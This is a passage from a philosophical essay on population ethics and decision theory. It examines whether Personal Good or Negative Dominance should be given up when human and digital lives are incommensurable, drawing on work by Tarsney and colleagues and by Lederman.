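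The argument then goes as follows:

1. Two outcomes that differ only in whether one person is an artist or a banker are incommensurable. So an outcome with one artist and one banker is incommensurable with an outcome with two artists, and also with one with two bankers.
2. Slightly improving the artists' lives doesn't change this.
3. So no outcome of Lottery 2 is at least as good as any outcome of Lottery 1, and by Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 isn't better.
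4. Under Lottery 1, each person has a half chance of the artist's life and a half chance of the banker's. Under Lottery 2, each has a half chance of the improved artist's life and a half chance of the banker's.
5. So by Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better.

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other. If we keep both principles, it seems we must give up the assumption that the artist's and banker's lives are incommensurable.

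The first step would fail for someone who thought one artist and one banker better for their variety. But as Tarsney and colleagues point out, that would only make it clearer that no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. To answer people who think equality makes two artists better, they would improve a life in Lottery 1 instead of the lives in Lottery 2. Personal Good would then favour Lottery 1, although none of its outcomes would be better than any outcome of Lottery 2. Their formal proof also needs only one improved life, so the second step can be weaker than it is here.

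Personal Good is attractive because it applies only when a lottery is clearly better for some individuals and no worse for the rest. Negative Dominance is attractive because it is hard to see what could make a lottery better if none of its prizes is better. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) gives the example of Mira, who likes both marbles and matchsticks. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles.

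Now we offer Mira a coin toss to decide which of these trades she makes. On average she would gain one marble and one matchstick, which she would certainly like. But she doesn't value gambling for its own sake, so if she doesn't prefer either trade to what she has, it would be strange for her to prefer the toss. Lederman suggests that averages are misleading here because they leave out the fact that Mira gets many of one thing only by losing some of the other.

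Negative Dominance is weaker than the principle that causes trouble in opaque sweetening. That principle applies if we can pair the prizes of two gambles so that neither prize in any pair is better. Negative Dominance applies only if no prize of one gamble is at least as good as any prize of the other. In opaque sweetening, the improved human life is better than the original one, so Negative Dominance doesn't apply. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023), a more technical paper, proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with Stochastic Dominance.

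The same paper shows that, given some natural assumptions about incomplete preferences, Negative Dominance conflicts with the standard Independence axiom, which says that if we prefer one gamble to another, we should still prefer it when we mix each with a third in the same proportion. Lederman develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence.

### Human and digital lives in the lotteries

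Suppose we replace the artist's life with a human life at 80, and the banker's with a digital life at 80. Lottery 1 always produces one life of each kind, worth 80 + 80r. Lottery 2 produces either two humans at 81, worth 162, or two digital minds at 80, worth 160r. Its average is 81 + 80r, which is one human unit more than Lottery 1 at every exchange rate. But the two humans are better than the mixed pair only when r is below 1.025, and the two digital minds only when r is above 1. Neither outcome is better than the mixed pair at every rate, so Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 isn't better than Lottery 1.

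Anyone who averages outcomes separately at each rate therefore has to reject Negative Dominance. A coin toss between two humans at 80 and two digital minds at 80 is worth 80 + 80r on average, which at every rate is more than the mixed plan with a human at 79. If the planners are free to toss a coin, the mixed plan is worse than the toss, so the permissive rule forbids it, as the strict rule does. Someone who accepts Negative Dominance would say that the toss isn't better than the mixed plan, because neither of its possible results is.

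Negative Dominance can also undermine Shulman and Bostrom's hedge. Suppose rD may be anything from 0.01H to 100,000H. Then A is better than C at the lowest rate and B is better than C at the highest, so C is incommensurable with both. At every rate, C is still better than the average result of a coin toss between A and B, since 0.9H + 0.9999rD is always more than 0.5H + 0.5rD. But Negative Dominance implies that C isn't better than the toss. With a much narrower range of rates, C would be better than A or B at every rate, so the conflict would disappear.

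In the simple argument, each individual could have either life. This is harder to accept when the lotteries include human and digital lives than when they include an artist's and a banker's. Tarsney and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that whatever matters about one individual's life could also be true of another's. They mention friendships and family ties as a possible objection, since nobody can be their own parent. The objection is much stronger if being human is essential to every human. A woman could have been a banker, but perhaps she couldn't have been a digital mind.

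Uploads may be an exception. Suppose a woman could have her brain scanned and run as software. If she would survive this, which is disputed, she could lead either a human life or a digital one, and the simple argument applies to her. But her life as an upload might be so much like a human life that the range of rates would be narrow and the two lives would seldom be on a par. If engineers then changed her until she was nothing like a human, the resulting mind might no longer be her.

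Tarsney and colleagues also give a more general argument, using groups instead of individuals. They designed it for incommensurable populations, but it avoids the problem about kinds because a member of a group may never exist. Suppose there are two groups, each with one possible human and one possible digital mind, and only one member of each group will ever exist.

| Possible individual | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
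|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in first group | 80 | Never exists | 81 | Never exists |
| Digital mind in first group | Never exists | 80 | Never exists | 80 |
| Human in second group | Never exists | 80 | 80 | Never exists |
| Digital mind in second group | 80 | Never exists | Never exists | 80 |

In this version, nobody could have been a member of another kind. Each of the four people has a half chance of existing in either lottery, so Personal Good applies. The human in the first group does better in Lottery 2 if they exist, and the other three have the same prospects in both lotteries, so Personal Good implies that Lottery 2 is better. But the outcomes of Lottery 2 are worth 161 and 160r, and those of Lottery 1 are worth 80 + 80r. Each outcome of Lottery 2 is incommensurable with each outcome of Lottery 1, so Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 isn't better.

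The argument therefore still works even if being human or digital is essential to an individual. Instead of assuming that one individual could have either life, it assumes that replacing a possible human with a possible digital mind can make an outcome neither better nor worse nor equally good. Believers in parity who add up welfare already accept this, as the colony's replacements showed. Sceptics who think nothing connects human and digital welfare face the same problem, because the outcomes would still be incommensurable. Planners could avoid the clash in their decisions by adopting a single exchange rate, but the clash would remain in judgements about which outcomes are better.

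### Which principle to give up

The first option is to accept that lives are never incommensurable. Then either there would be a precise fact about whether the schoolteacher's life is better than the mathematical digital mind's, or "better" would be vague. The argument doesn't show what the precise fact would be or how anyone could find it. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge another reason for doubt, that principles about lotteries seem the wrong place to look for an answer. How two lives compare seems to be a more basic question than how to rank gambles between them.

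We could instead reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians already do. Suppose one coin toss will give two people either a welfare of 1 each or 0 each, and another will decide which of them gets slightly more than 1 and which gets 0. Each person has a slightly better prospect in the second lottery, so Personal Good favours it, but an egalitarian may prefer the first, which guarantees equality. One might also doubt that a lottery can be good for anybody, since we don't benefit from how our lives might have turned out. Ralf Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, told Tarsney and colleagues that he would reject Personal Good.

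Neither reason has much to do with incommensurability, though. The concern for equality also doesn't explain what is wrong with Lottery 2 in the original example, because the two people in it always end up with the same life. So someone who rejects Personal Good only to make room for parity needs a better explanation.

Even people who think that lives are always comparable may have to give up one of the principles in some cases. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes. With probability 1/3, one person exists with welfare −1. With probability 2/9, that person has +1 and two more people have −1. With probability 4/27, those three have +1 and four more have −1, and so on. Each possible person has a two-thirds chance of +1 if they exist, but total welfare is always −1. Reversing every sign gives a lottery in which that chance is only one third but the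 total is always +1.

Personal Good implies that the lottery certain to have a negative total is better. If better outcomes are those with higher totals, Negative Dominance implies that this lottery can't be better, so at least one of the principles is sometimes false. This weakens the argument for keeping both when the number of possible results is finite.

Tarsney and colleagues think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural option for believers in incommensurability. They suggest replacing it with a weaker condition, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ from one completion to another. In the human and digital version, the two humans are better than the mixed pair at low exchange rates and the two digital minds are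 better than it at high ones, so Lottery 2 meets this condition.

Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody and others have defended principles for choosing between incommensurable prospects that are even stronger than Negative Dominance. This solution requires rejecting those principles. But they are the ones that let the planners ignore an improvement with no downside in opaque sweetening, so rejecting them seems acceptable.

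The weaker principle is easiest to accept if incommensurability is vagueness, because then it is definitely true that one of Lottery 2's outcomes is better than the mixed pair, though it is indeterminate which one. If the lives are on a par, neither outcome is better, so Lottery 2 must be better for some other reason. Tarsney and colleagues describe a reason that would appeal to people who think ethics is fundamentally about individuals. On this view, the overall value of an outcome only summarises how things go for each individual, and the summary can leave out something important. Lottery 2 is better because it gives the human in the first group a better prospect and nobody a worse one. A believer in parity can accept this explanation, but must also accept that one lottery can be better than another even though none of the colonies it could produce is better than any the other could produce.
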